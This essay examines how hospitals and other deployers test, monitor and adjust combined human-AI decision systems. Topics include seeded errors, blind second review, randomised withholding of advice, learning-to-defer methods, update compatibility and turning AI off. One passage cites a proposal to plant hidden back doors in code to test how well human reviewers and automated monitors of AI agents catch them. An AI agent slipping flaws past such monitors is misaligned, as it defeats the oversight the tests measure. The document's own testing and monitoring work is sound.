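Incentives can make people check more carefully. Shimabukuro (2026), in an essay written with help from Claude, describes an experiment in which financial rewards raised the share of wrong AI answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even with rewards and feedback, people were still 44 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Paying staff for overrides would encourage them to reject correct advice, so any reward should depend on whether the final decision was correct.

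Oversight can be tedious even when the workload is manageable. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, which they found manageable but boring, tedious and tiring. One complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because tutors were there to help students, not to oversee an AI.

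The tutors were also unsure how the assistant should behave and whether their comments made any difference. After two months, the researchers gave them a new interface that let them choose which conversations to review, save conversations for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. Seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well they understood the task and its effects. The tutors valued being able to choose and share conversations, but seven of the eight rated their connection with other people no higher than before.

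The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show that the interface caused these changes. It also focused on the tutors' experience of the work, so it provides no evidence that they caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

The tutors still had doubts about their impact with the new interface. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before using it, so it led to only one change in the assistant's instructions. Faas and colleagues regard this as a problem with the oversight itself, which a better interface can't fix. Tutors who never learn whether anyone acted on a problem they reported have little reason to look carefully for the next one.

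## How can the combined system be tested and monitored?

Before releasing an AI system, a deployer can test the decisions that its intended users make with it. Testing only the software on stored cases leaves out the users, who can affect the result before the AI produces any output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, probably because the operators chose different views and pressed with different force. Their own recommendations about biopsies were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few to generalise from, but a test on stored images could not have revealed the variation between operators.

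### Testing people with good, mediocre and poor advice

Joint Activity Testing is a method for measuring how people perform when the AI does well, struggles or fails. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed it in 2020. Testers pick cases that cover the whole range of AI performance, have people work through them with and without the AI, and report the results separately for each level of AI performance instead of averaging them.

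In their largest study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They saw each patient's vital signs and lab results alone, with the AI's percentage prediction of an emergency, with AI annotations pointing out relevant data, or with both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages refer to how well participants distinguished emergency patients from the others. For example, if participants without AI rated their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a 60% improvement would widen the three-point gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close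 the gap, and a 120% loss would leave participants slightly more concerned about non-emergency patients than about emergencies.

Adding annotations to the predictions made little difference, even when the annotated data contradicted the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the solid red bar showing the prediction overwhelmed everything else. Call workers at the child welfare hotline seemed to resist wrong scores because they had other evidence, but the nursing students also had other evidence and were still misled by wrong predictions.

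An average would have hidden most of this. If the typical gain is 60% when the AI is right and the typical loss is 108% when it misleads people, an AI that misled people in 5% of cases and was right in the rest would produce an average improvement of about 52%. A hospital that saw only that figure would not learn that, for one patient in 20, its nurses could no longer tell whether the patient was in danger.

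The test can't provide the 5%, because the researchers choose how often the AI fails, so a deployer has to estimate that share from its own cases. Most of the participants were undergraduates, who may be easier to mislead than experienced intensive care nurses. Joint Activity Tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests, although most of the laboratory's earlier ones needed only 20 to 30 participants. Morey and colleagues warn against just patching the failures a test turns up, since no test covers every situation. They would rather evaluate whether people can recognise and recover from failures nobody expected.

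### What to log once the system is in use

For each decision, a deployer should record the AI's advice, the user's first judgement if they gave one, the final decision, the time spent, the reason for any override and the eventual outcome. It should also record the version of the AI, because the effects of an update could otherwise be mistaken for a change in staff behaviour.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
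|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Sudden changes, and differences between teams or groups of patients | Whether the overrides were right, or whether anyone checked the accepted advice |
| Changes from first judgement to final decision | How often the advice changed someone's mind and, once the right answer is known, whether it helped | Whether false reassurance stopped users from looking further |
| Time spent | Decisions too fast for the user to have examined the evidence | Whether a long look was a careful one |
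| Reasons for overrides | Recurring faults, such as flags on the same normal vein | Why users accepted the rest of the advice |
| Outcomes | Which decisions ended badly | What would have happened after a different decision |

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to calculate and the easiest to misread. Like the agreement rate, it doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones, even when it matches the AI's error rate. A rate near zero could mean the advice is excellent or nobody is checking it.

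Measuring both how much people change an AI's output and how long they spend correcting it can sometimes give warning that they have stopped checking it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations for radiologists, considers software that outlines an organ or tumour for a radiologist to correct. If the final outlines move closer to the AI's while radiologists spend less time on corrections, and the AI has not changed, they may have begun to accept its outlines without checking. But the same changes could occur because the scans have become easier or the radiologists more practised. To find out, the department would need to have someone outline some of the same scans without the AI.

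Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety organisation ECRI, makes a similar point about AI-assisted X-rays in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at every image, but the clinician may only glance at it, and the hospital still won't know how often they catch serious errors. A deployer can measure this by planting known errors, having someone decide a sample of cases again, or withholding the AI's advice at random.

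### Planting known errors

Airports have used threat image projection to test security screeners for years. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag, records whether the screener finds it and gives the screener feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

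The arithmetic for an AI system is the same. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The margin of error for a share p measured on n cases is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here gives 6.8, or about 7 percentage points either way. A deployer can use this to estimate how many real errors got through. If the same reviewers corrected 30 real errors during the test, and those 30 were 60% of the total, the AI made about 50 errors and the reviewers missed about 20. With the margin of error, the number missed could be anywhere from 15 to 27.

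All of this assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, which is hard to guarantee. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's projected images. After correcting for the mix of images, they found that 34% had a visible artefact or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons, and their hit rate would then overstate their ability to find real weapons. A hospital could avoid crude fakes by planting mistakes its AI has made on past patients.

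Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. People miss more when targets are rare, and airports add fictional threats partly to counteract this. At the Stockholm hospital, 200 seeded errors in five months would outnumber the bleeds that the best software missed by about twelve to one. Radiologists would probably become more watchful, so the measured rate would hold only while the seeding continued. They would also have about 5% more scans to read. Mixing in past cases with correct advice would make sense, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected all advice would get a perfect score.

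No seeded error should be able to affect a patient. A false all-clear attached to a patient's new scan could delay treatment if the radiologist accepted it. An old scan with a known diagnosis is safer to use, provided the system removes it before anyone acts on the report.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes similar tests for staff who review AI agents' work. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US clinical laboratories already have to analyze samples whose results only the assessors know. AI companies have tested their automated monitors with planted failures, but as of November 2026 none had published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

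### Blind second review

In a blind second review, a colleague decides a random sample of past cases without seeing the AI's advice or the first decision. Because these cases contain real errors, nobody has to invent realistic ones. The review can also find errors that the user and the AI both made, provided the sample includes cases where they agreed.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment reviews in the main US food assistance programme, illustrates why reviewers should also check unflagged cases. If the AI caught 60% of detectable errors, reviewing only the flagged cases would bring 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review would raise this to 25. Even if the AI caught every detectable error, adding ordinary review would raise the number from 21 to 27, because the AI cannot detect some kinds of error. These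 figures come from the simulation's assumptions, not from actual reviews.

Detecting rare errors requires large samples. The Stockholm radiologists and the best software both missed seven bleeds in 3,902 scans, so a random tenth of the scans would probably contain one of them or none. If a second reader checks 300 scans and finds no missed bleed, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 39 missed bleeds in the full set. A hospital can improve its chances of finding errors by sampling more heavily where they are likely, such as scans that the AI cleared with low confidence. It must then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

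The second reviewer can also be wrong. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), annotators judged decisions made by clinical AI systems. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and only 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low just because nearly all cases fall into one category, but these figures are too low to justify treating one reviewer's opinion as the right answer. A hospital would do better to have several reviewers decide each case independently and to use later tests or scans where they exist.

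### Withholding advice at random

Seeded errors and second reviews measure how well people decide with the AI, but not how well they would decide without it. A deployer can measure the difference by hiding the advice in a random share of cases and comparing accuracy with and without it. If users are right in 88% of cases with advice and 84% without it, the advice raises accuracy by four percentage points. With 1,000 cases in each group, the margin of error for that difference is about three points.

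Comparing results before and after the AI's introduction is less reliable, because staffing, patients and treatments may have changed at the same time. Random assignment avoids this problem. Groups can be randomised instead of individual cases, which can be impractical to randomise if a whole ward works from the same display. The trial of CONCERN, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be deteriorating, randomised groups of patients together. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, preliminary results showed 35.6% lower mortality and 11.2% shorter stays with the system. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* notes that the trial has since appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

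That result also shows the ethical limit of withholding advice. If a warning system might reduce deaths by a third, a hospital can't keep hiding its warnings from some patients just to measure their effect. Withholding advice is easiest to justify when it is still unclear whether the advice helps, patients without it still get the usual standard of care, and an ethics committee has agreed to stopping rules.

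A hospital that can't introduce a tool everywhere at once can also randomise the order. In a stepped-wedge study, all units start without the tool and switch to it at different times, so those still waiting serve as the comparison. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned study of this kind for a model that predicts deterioration. Alternatively, the hospital can record the user's first judgement before showing the advice. This gives every patient the benefit of the AI, but has the drawbacks described earlier.

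Even randomly withholding the AI doesn't show how staff would perform if they had never used it. After the Polish endoscopists started using AI, they found fewer growths on days without it than they had before. If the AI caused that drop, comparing their days with and without it would overstate its benefit. A hospital therefore needs a record of unaided performance from before the launch.

### Why outcomes can mislead

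Judging an alarm by what happened to the patients it flagged can understate its accuracy, because staff may have prevented the events it predicted. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would have deteriorated without treatment, and staff respond and prevent 40 of these events. The hospital's records then show only 20 events among the flagged patients, so the alarm appears to have been right 20% of the time, when it was right 60% of the time.

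The alarm appears less accurate when staff respond to it well. It would appear to be right 60% of the time if they ignored every flag, but only 5% of the time if they prevented 55 of the 60 events. A manager who relied on these figures might switch off the alarm in the ward that was using it best.

Predictions can also make themselves come true. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient won't survive and doctors withdraw treatment because of it, the patient's death will make the prediction look correct. An early warning score can have a subtler version of this problem if its inputs include what staff do. CONCERN's score depends partly on how often nurses check on a patient. If a high score leads nurses to check more often, those checks could keep the score high even when the patient is stable.

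The outcomes of some decisions stay unknown. Suppose a child welfare hotline receives 1,000 calls and investigates 400. The agency learns which of those 400 families needed help, but usually not which of the other 600 did. If 2% of the 600 needed help, the agency missed 12 families, and if 10% did, it missed 60. Its records could look the same in both cases. Investigating a random sample of the 600 would let the agency estimate how many it missed, but an investigation is a serious intrusion, so the agency may have to rely on later reports about the same families.

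*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists delayed outcome data among the challenges of monitoring medical AI. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months. Outcome data usually arrived within hours or days in acute care but took weeks for diagnosis and imaging. If a model fails during that time, staff may keep using it until someone can calculate its error rate.

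Hospitals sometimes avoid the wait by treating the doctor's final decision as the right answer, which makes the AI look better than it is. The best product in Stockholm found 159 of 176 bleeds, or 90.3%. If only the 152 bleeds that the radiologists reported had counted, its score would have been 142 of 152, or 93.4%, because the bleeds that both the radiologists and the software missed would have been left out. The software would have scored 100% if the radiologists had simply copied it, so an AI can seem to improve because people have stopped disagreeing with it.

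Retraining on such data can make the errors permanent. If a radiologist accepts a false all-clear, the scan enters the training data as normal, and the next version learns to clear similar scans. In the alarm example, the 40 patients who stayed well because of treatment would be recorded as false alarms. A model retrained on those records without information about the treatment could learn to stop flagging patients like the ones its warnings had helped. Blind reviews and cases with withheld advice help because they provide decisions made without the AI's advice, although using the AI may already have changed users' habits.

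### What hospitals do in practice

Estimates of how many hospitals monitor their AI depend on what counts as monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that 58.1% of US hospitals did so after launch in 2024, which seems to count only those that monitored all or most of their predictive models. When hospitals that monitored only a few are included, the figure was 79% of hospitals using predictive AI. Hospitals reported this themselves and were asked only about the models, so a hospital could say yes without measuring whether its doctors caught the AI's errors.

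Published research provides few examples of monitoring that includes users. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found little direct evidence on live monitoring of any kind. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 clinical AI studies, none of which reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't report, so the title claims more than the evidence supports.

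The staff time required is one likely reason. At Stanford, auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months, according to Scientific American's report on the staffing that medical AI needs. At that rate, auditing 20 models once would take 1,150 hours, or about 29 weeks of full-time work. If a blind second reading takes ten minutes, 300 would take a radiologist 50 hours. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes monitoring as a recurring service, with dashboards and weekly meetings at one US health system. It warns that treating monitoring as general IT overhead can hide the work it takes from other services.

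Skipping monitoring also has consequences. The University of Pennsylvania's algorithm for predicting deaths among cancer patients became seven percentage points less accurate during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that found this decline, told a reporter that the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to discuss patients' wishes, and that many institutions don't routinely monitor their tools.

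Hospitals may eventually get more outside help. Schabacker said in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had given ECRI a contract to develop a way to evaluate AI devices in actual use, and that it was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable.

### Surveillance and distorted targets

Staff have good reason to worry about a system that records how long a nurse looks at each screen and how often she accepts a planted error, because a hospital could easily use those records to discipline her. Staff who expect punishment may stop reporting their own mistakes, and those reports are among the few ways a hospital learns about errors that the log doesn't record.

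Small samples are one reason for restraint in judging individuals by seeded errors. If the Stockholm hospital spread 200 seeded errors over its 49 on-call radiologists, each would see about four. A radiologist who normally catches 60% of errors would catch one or none of the four about 18% of the time by chance. The test would therefore be useful for measuring the department but nearly worthless for measuring most individuals. The hospital could publish only group results, give individuals private feedback, and tell staff in advance that it plants errors, but not where.

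This doesn't entirely remove the conflict. Airports do act on individual hit rates, because they show each screener enough fictional threats to measure that screener's rate and because a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people. If repeated tests show that one doctor misses nearly everything, a hospital can't ignore the results for the sake of privacy. Before collecting any data, the hospital should decide who may see the data and what evidence would justify action against an individual.

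Targets can also distort the behaviour they are meant to improve. Staff with a minimum override rate may reject correct advice to reach it, and staff with a minimum reading time may leave a scan open while doing something else. A target for catching seeded errors has the same weakness, since an airport screener can catch every fictional gun by stopping every bag. Airports can check for this by counting how many harmless bags each screener stops. A hospital would be safer using override rates and reading times only as prompts to investigate, and judging the combined system by blind reviews. These are harder to game because staff don't know which cases a colleague will decide again.

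## How is the combined system adjusted when monitoring finds a problem?

When a hospital finds that its radiologists are missing more bleeds despite the software, it first has to find out why. The software may have got worse, radiologists may be checking unflagged scans less carefully, more patients may have bleeds, or some scans may never reach the software. These causes can produce almost the same number of missed bleeds, but they need different corrections.

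Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients with bleeds in six months. The software fails to flag 20 of them, and radiologists miss 40% of those 20, so eight bleeds go unreported. For simplicity, assume that radiologists accept every correct flag. In the next six months, the number of missed bleeds roughly doubles. Any of these changes could explain it:

| What changed | Bleeds | Bleeds without a flag | Share of those that radiologists miss | Missed bleeds |
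|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first six months) | 200 | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Twice as many patients have bleeds | 400 | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| The software misses twice as many | 200 | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| Radiologists check unflagged scans less | 200 | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| A tenth of scans never reach the software | 200 | 38 | 40% | 15 |

If the number of patients with bleeds has doubled, the hospital still misses 4% of bleeds. It may need more radiologists, but no part of the system has failed. The hospital can check the software by rerunning it on old scans with known diagnoses. Different results from before would point to an update or a technical fault. If the software performs as before on the old scans but worse on recent ones, the patients or the images have probably changed, perhaps because of a new scanner. The hospital can also use a blind second review to measure how many of the software's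 misses the radiologists catch, and check server logs for scans that never arrived. One evaluation in the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that a tool had failed to process 5.5% of scans with a bleed.

According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, most methods for correcting medical AI apply a preset fix without examining why performance fell. If performance fell because radiologists had stopped checking scans the model hadn't flagged, retraining the model would not help, and a better model might lead them to check even less.

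The cause of a problem is harder to identify when the correct answers arrive late. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a method that doesn't need them. It distinguishes prevalence shift, a change in how many patients have the disease, from covariate shift, a change in the images. The method uses the model's outputs to estimate how common the disease has become, then draws a set of older images with the same share of disease and compares it with the new images. If the two sets still differ, the images have changed; otherwise, the change in prevalence explains the original difference.

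The wrong correction can do harm. Lowering the software's probability estimates makes sense if it flags fewer scans because fewer patients have bleeds, but if the cause is a new scanner that makes bleeds look fainter, lowering them would make the software miss even more bleeds. Monitoring the software's outputs may not reveal a scanner change. When Roschewitz and colleagues tested this with 250 mammography exams, a method that compared only outputs detected a change of scanners 25% of the time, while most methods that compared image features detected it at least 80% of the time. They simulated the changes with public datasets, none of which contained head scans. Their method also examines only the images and the model, so it can't detect changes in how radiologists work.

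The problem may also affect only some patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes statistical tests to detect large accuracy losses in any subgroup and identify variables that could explain them. An expert has to confirm the cause before choosing a correction for the affected subgroup.

### Moving the alert threshold

Bleed detectors often score each scan and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. If the score is a calibrated probability p, flagging a scan is worthwhile when

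p × harm of a missed bleed > (1 − p) × harm of a false alarm

If a missed bleed is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag every scan where the probability of a bleed is above 1/21, or about 5%. A threshold of 50% would make sense only if both errors were equally bad. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025) describes small bleeds that the software had located but not flagged, because their scores fell below its default threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold could have caught these, but not bleeds that the software didn't detect at all.

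Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a bleed detector on the same 996 scans, 103 of which showed a bleed (*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*). The versions differed in their training, but choosing between them involves the same trade-off as changing the threshold.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 23 | 12 |
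| False alarms | 22 | 44 |
| Share of flags that were right | 78.4% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 94.4% |

The later version is less accurate overall, but it flags 11 more bleeds while raising 22 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a missed bleed is more than twice as bad as a false alarm and radiologists take the flags as seriously as before. If they accepted 95% of the earlier version's 80 correct flags, they would find 76 bleeds from those flags. To find as many with the later version, they would have to accept about 84% of its 91 correct flags. If the extra false alarms pushed their acceptance rate below that, the hospital would have been better off with the earlier version.

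False alarms are a bigger problem where bleeds are rarer. About 10% of these scans showed a bleed, compared with 4.5% in Stockholm. If the later version had the same error rates in Stockholm, more than half of its flags there would be false.

A hospital can also change whose findings it acts on. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* combined an AI's readings of chest X-rays with those of one emergency physician. Acting when either found a problem gave a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity (the share of normal X-rays correctly cleared) of 90.0%. Acting only when both did lowered sensitivity to 45.0% and raised specificity to 99.5%. The figures come from a simulation in which neither reader influenced the other, so results might differ if the physician saw the AI's answer.

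### Handing cases to the person

Under deferral, the AI decides the cases it handles better and gives the rest to a person, who decides them without its advice. This is close to the arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues recommended after finding that radiologists combined AI predictions badly with their own judgement. A case should go to the person if

person's chance of being right − AI's chance of being right > cost of the person's time

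where the cost is the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify the extra work.

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and is right on 99% of the easiest 900 and 60% of the other 100. Alone, it gets 891 + 60 = 951 right, or 95.1%. If a radiologist who is right on 85% of the hard scans decides only those, the total rises to 891 + 85 = 976, or 97.6%. The hospital avoids 25 errors with 100 readings, so deferral is worthwhile if avoiding one error justifies the time for four readings.

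The gain depends on the AI deferring the right scans. If it deferred 100 scans at random and the radiologist got 85 of them right, accuracy would fall to about 94.1%. Even when deferral works, nine of the remaining 24 errors are on scans that nobody looks at, so the hospital still has to review a sample of those scans.

The simplest rule is to defer whenever the AI's confidence is low, an idea that dates back at least to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. Tombach and colleagues tried sending scans with a confidence score below 60% for human review. Commercial products don't always give a usable confidence score, but *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) presents a way to estimate confidence for each scan with a separate group of models, without access to the product's internal workings.

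When a model has low confidence in a case, the person may be even less likely to be right, so low confidence alone is not a good reason to defer. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by David Madras and colleagues, introduced learning to defer, in which the model learns from past cases where the person tends to do well or badly and uses this to decide what to hand over. At each deferral rate they tested, this gave higher accuracy than a model that considered only its own uncertainty. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag found a way to train the classifier and the deferral rule together that, in theory, is guaranteed to lead to the best rule. They added "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and rewarded that answer in training whenever the human expert had been right about the case.

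The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. It learns when to rely on an AI from the AI's confidence scores, clinicians' opinions and the correct diagnoses. On a large set of British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives for only three of five commercial AI products. The researchers used stored cases and existing clinical opinions, so they didn't test how clinicians would perform if CoDoC chose which cases they read.

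A fixed rule also does not account for changes in a person's accuracy during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system learns how an expert's accuracy tends to change over time and uses feedback on recent decisions. In a test on chest X-rays, it raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. The AUROC is the chance that the system ranks a random case with a disease above a random case without it.

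The radiologist in that test was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to compare. The system can track the expert's performance only through deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it may not detect when the radiologist recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that the AI takes over more decisions as the person tires, which leaves less human oversight if the AI is wrong.

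### What happens when people see only the deferred cases

Deferral changes the mix of cases the person sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the AI passed roughly a tenth of all cases to a person, these included 38 to 48% of the cases with a collapsed lung.

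To see how such a mix affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% of the images were. They did worse on whichever type was more common. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and changed correct answers to match.

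The explanation is tentative, and radiologists who know how the AI selects cases might behave differently. The result is the opposite of the tendency to miss rare targets, mentioned earlier. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a radiologist will be as accurate on deferred scans as on an ordinary mix. In the example above, if the radiologist got 75% of the deferred scans right instead of 85%, total accuracy would be 96.6%, and the gain from deferral would shrink from 2.5 percentage points to 1.5. The hospital could measure the difference in accuracy by mixing ordinary scans into the deferred ones, or it could tell radiologists what mix to expect.

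### Why a better model can make the pair worse

Updating the model when the AI is at fault can introduce new mistakes, because users may have learned when to trust the old version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor using an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. If the doctor had been checking the predictions for everyone else and catching all five errors per 100 patients, the pair would have made no mistakes with the old version. With the same checks, two errors per 100 would get through with the new one.

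Bansal and colleagues tested this idea with a game in which online workers and an AI sorted objects as defective or not defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed, but they earned nothing for doing so. The AI's errors followed a simple pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares, and workers could learn the pattern from feedback after each round.

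Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers' scores improved when the update introduced no new kinds of error. But if the AI began to fail on objects it used to get right, workers did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to relearn its pattern of errors. Their performance later stabilised.

Real users seldom get such quick feedback, so relearning could take them much longer. But if they see as few errors as the Stockholm radiologists would have, they may never have learned the old version's error pattern, so an update would disrupt less.

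Bansal and colleagues propose measuring the compatibility of an update:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 200 patients to predict deaths in hospital, then trained a replacement on 5,000. The replacement's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. Developers can improve compatibility by adding a penalty to the training objective for each new error. Up to a point, this reduces accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility can make the new model noticeably less accurate. A high score also doesn't guarantee safety. In the doctor's case, compatibility could be about 98% (93 of 95), and the new errors would still occur where the doctor had stopped checking.

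Language models pose the same problem. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 against users' requirements and found that performance declined in 22.9% of cases. Large declines were nearly twice as common for requirements not stated in the prompt. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A deployer that relies on an unstated behavior should add it to the prompt and test for it after each update.

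### Releasing an update and going back

A hospital can introduce an update in stages. It can first run the new version on stored scans with known diagnoses and list the bleeds that only the old version finds. It can then run the new version silently alongside the old one, let a small group of radiologists use it, and extend it to everyone if their decisions remain accurate. The stored scans matter because rare errors emerge slowly in a silent run. A hospital like the one in Stockholm sees about 35 bleeds a month, so if the new version missed one in twenty of the bleeds that the old one found, only one or two such cases would appear each month.

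Keeping the old version makes it easier to revert an update, but reverting can also cause new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studied language models that judge search results, found that reverting a successful update could break many more correct answers than the update had. Using both versions is not a simple solution either. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) sent the 10% of requests that seemed riskiest for the new model back to the old one. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because the old model also gave wrong answers to some requests that the new one had answered correctly.

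Users also need to know that the AI has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that telling them about an update can help restore trust after failures. Restored trust is useful only if the system is reliable enough to justify it, so a notice should also say which cases the system now gets wrong. The doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example needs to know that the new version makes mistakes on elderly patients. A notice saying only that accuracy has risen to 98% would be true, but it might lead the doctor to check even less.

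### Turning the AI off

When a hospital can't fix a problem quickly, it can restrict or suspend the AI. In Gaube and colleagues' CT example, a governance committee limits the AI to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and reports the fault to the vendor. Similarly, if errors came from only one scanner, a hospital could turn off the AI for that scanner alone.

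The hospital should decide in advance who has the authority to turn off the software at night and what evidence would justify it. It also needs a worklist that radiologists can use without the software's ordering, a way to tell users that flags have stopped, and a record of which past scans the fault affected so that radiologists can reread them. Afterwards, someone has to decide what standard the software must meet before it is used again.

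Staff also need the time and skill to do the work without the AI. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists did 44% less reading with the AI. If a screening programme had staffed for that lower workload, turning off the AI would increase the reading work by about 79% (1 / 0.56). A programme that uses all the saved time elsewhere may be unable to stop using the AI even when it has good reason to.

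Suspending the software can also harm patients. The best software in Stockholm found 17 bleeds that the on-call radiologists had missed. A hospital that turned off a similar product after a minor fault might therefore miss more bleeds than if it had left the product running.

### Should some decisions have no person in them?

If people often fail to catch the AI's errors, the adjustment may be to stop relying on them to do so. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, the law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues for this with some medical AI because he thinks most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate its recommendations. For now, he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles. In the longer term, he wants regulators to have AI tested with minimal clinician involvement, and experts to audit random samples of its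 work. Such systems could also serve places with few doctors, where requiring expert review may leave patients with no service.

Normal chest X-rays are a plausible candidate for reporting by AI alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal for AI to report the X-rays it classes as normal and leave the rest to radiologists. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. Studies using thresholds set for this purpose have found sensitivities above 99%, with specificities of 28 to 67%. At those rates, the AI would wrongly clear fewer than ten of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays and would report 280 to 670 of every 1,000 normal ones by itself, so the time saved varies a great deal between products.

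One objection is that a person may notice something the AI was not built to consider. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. This is a strong reason to keep a doctor in charge of the patient's care, but that doctor does not have to be the one who reads the X-ray. As explained earlier, a hospital also cannot assume that people will catch the AI's rare errors.

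Another objection is that patients should be able to contest a decision. Nash and colleagues propose a workflow that lets doctors request a radiologist's review, and they want patients to be able to opt out of autonomous reporting. These options would protect patients who suspect an error, but patients who trust a false all-clear have no reason to use them. In a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

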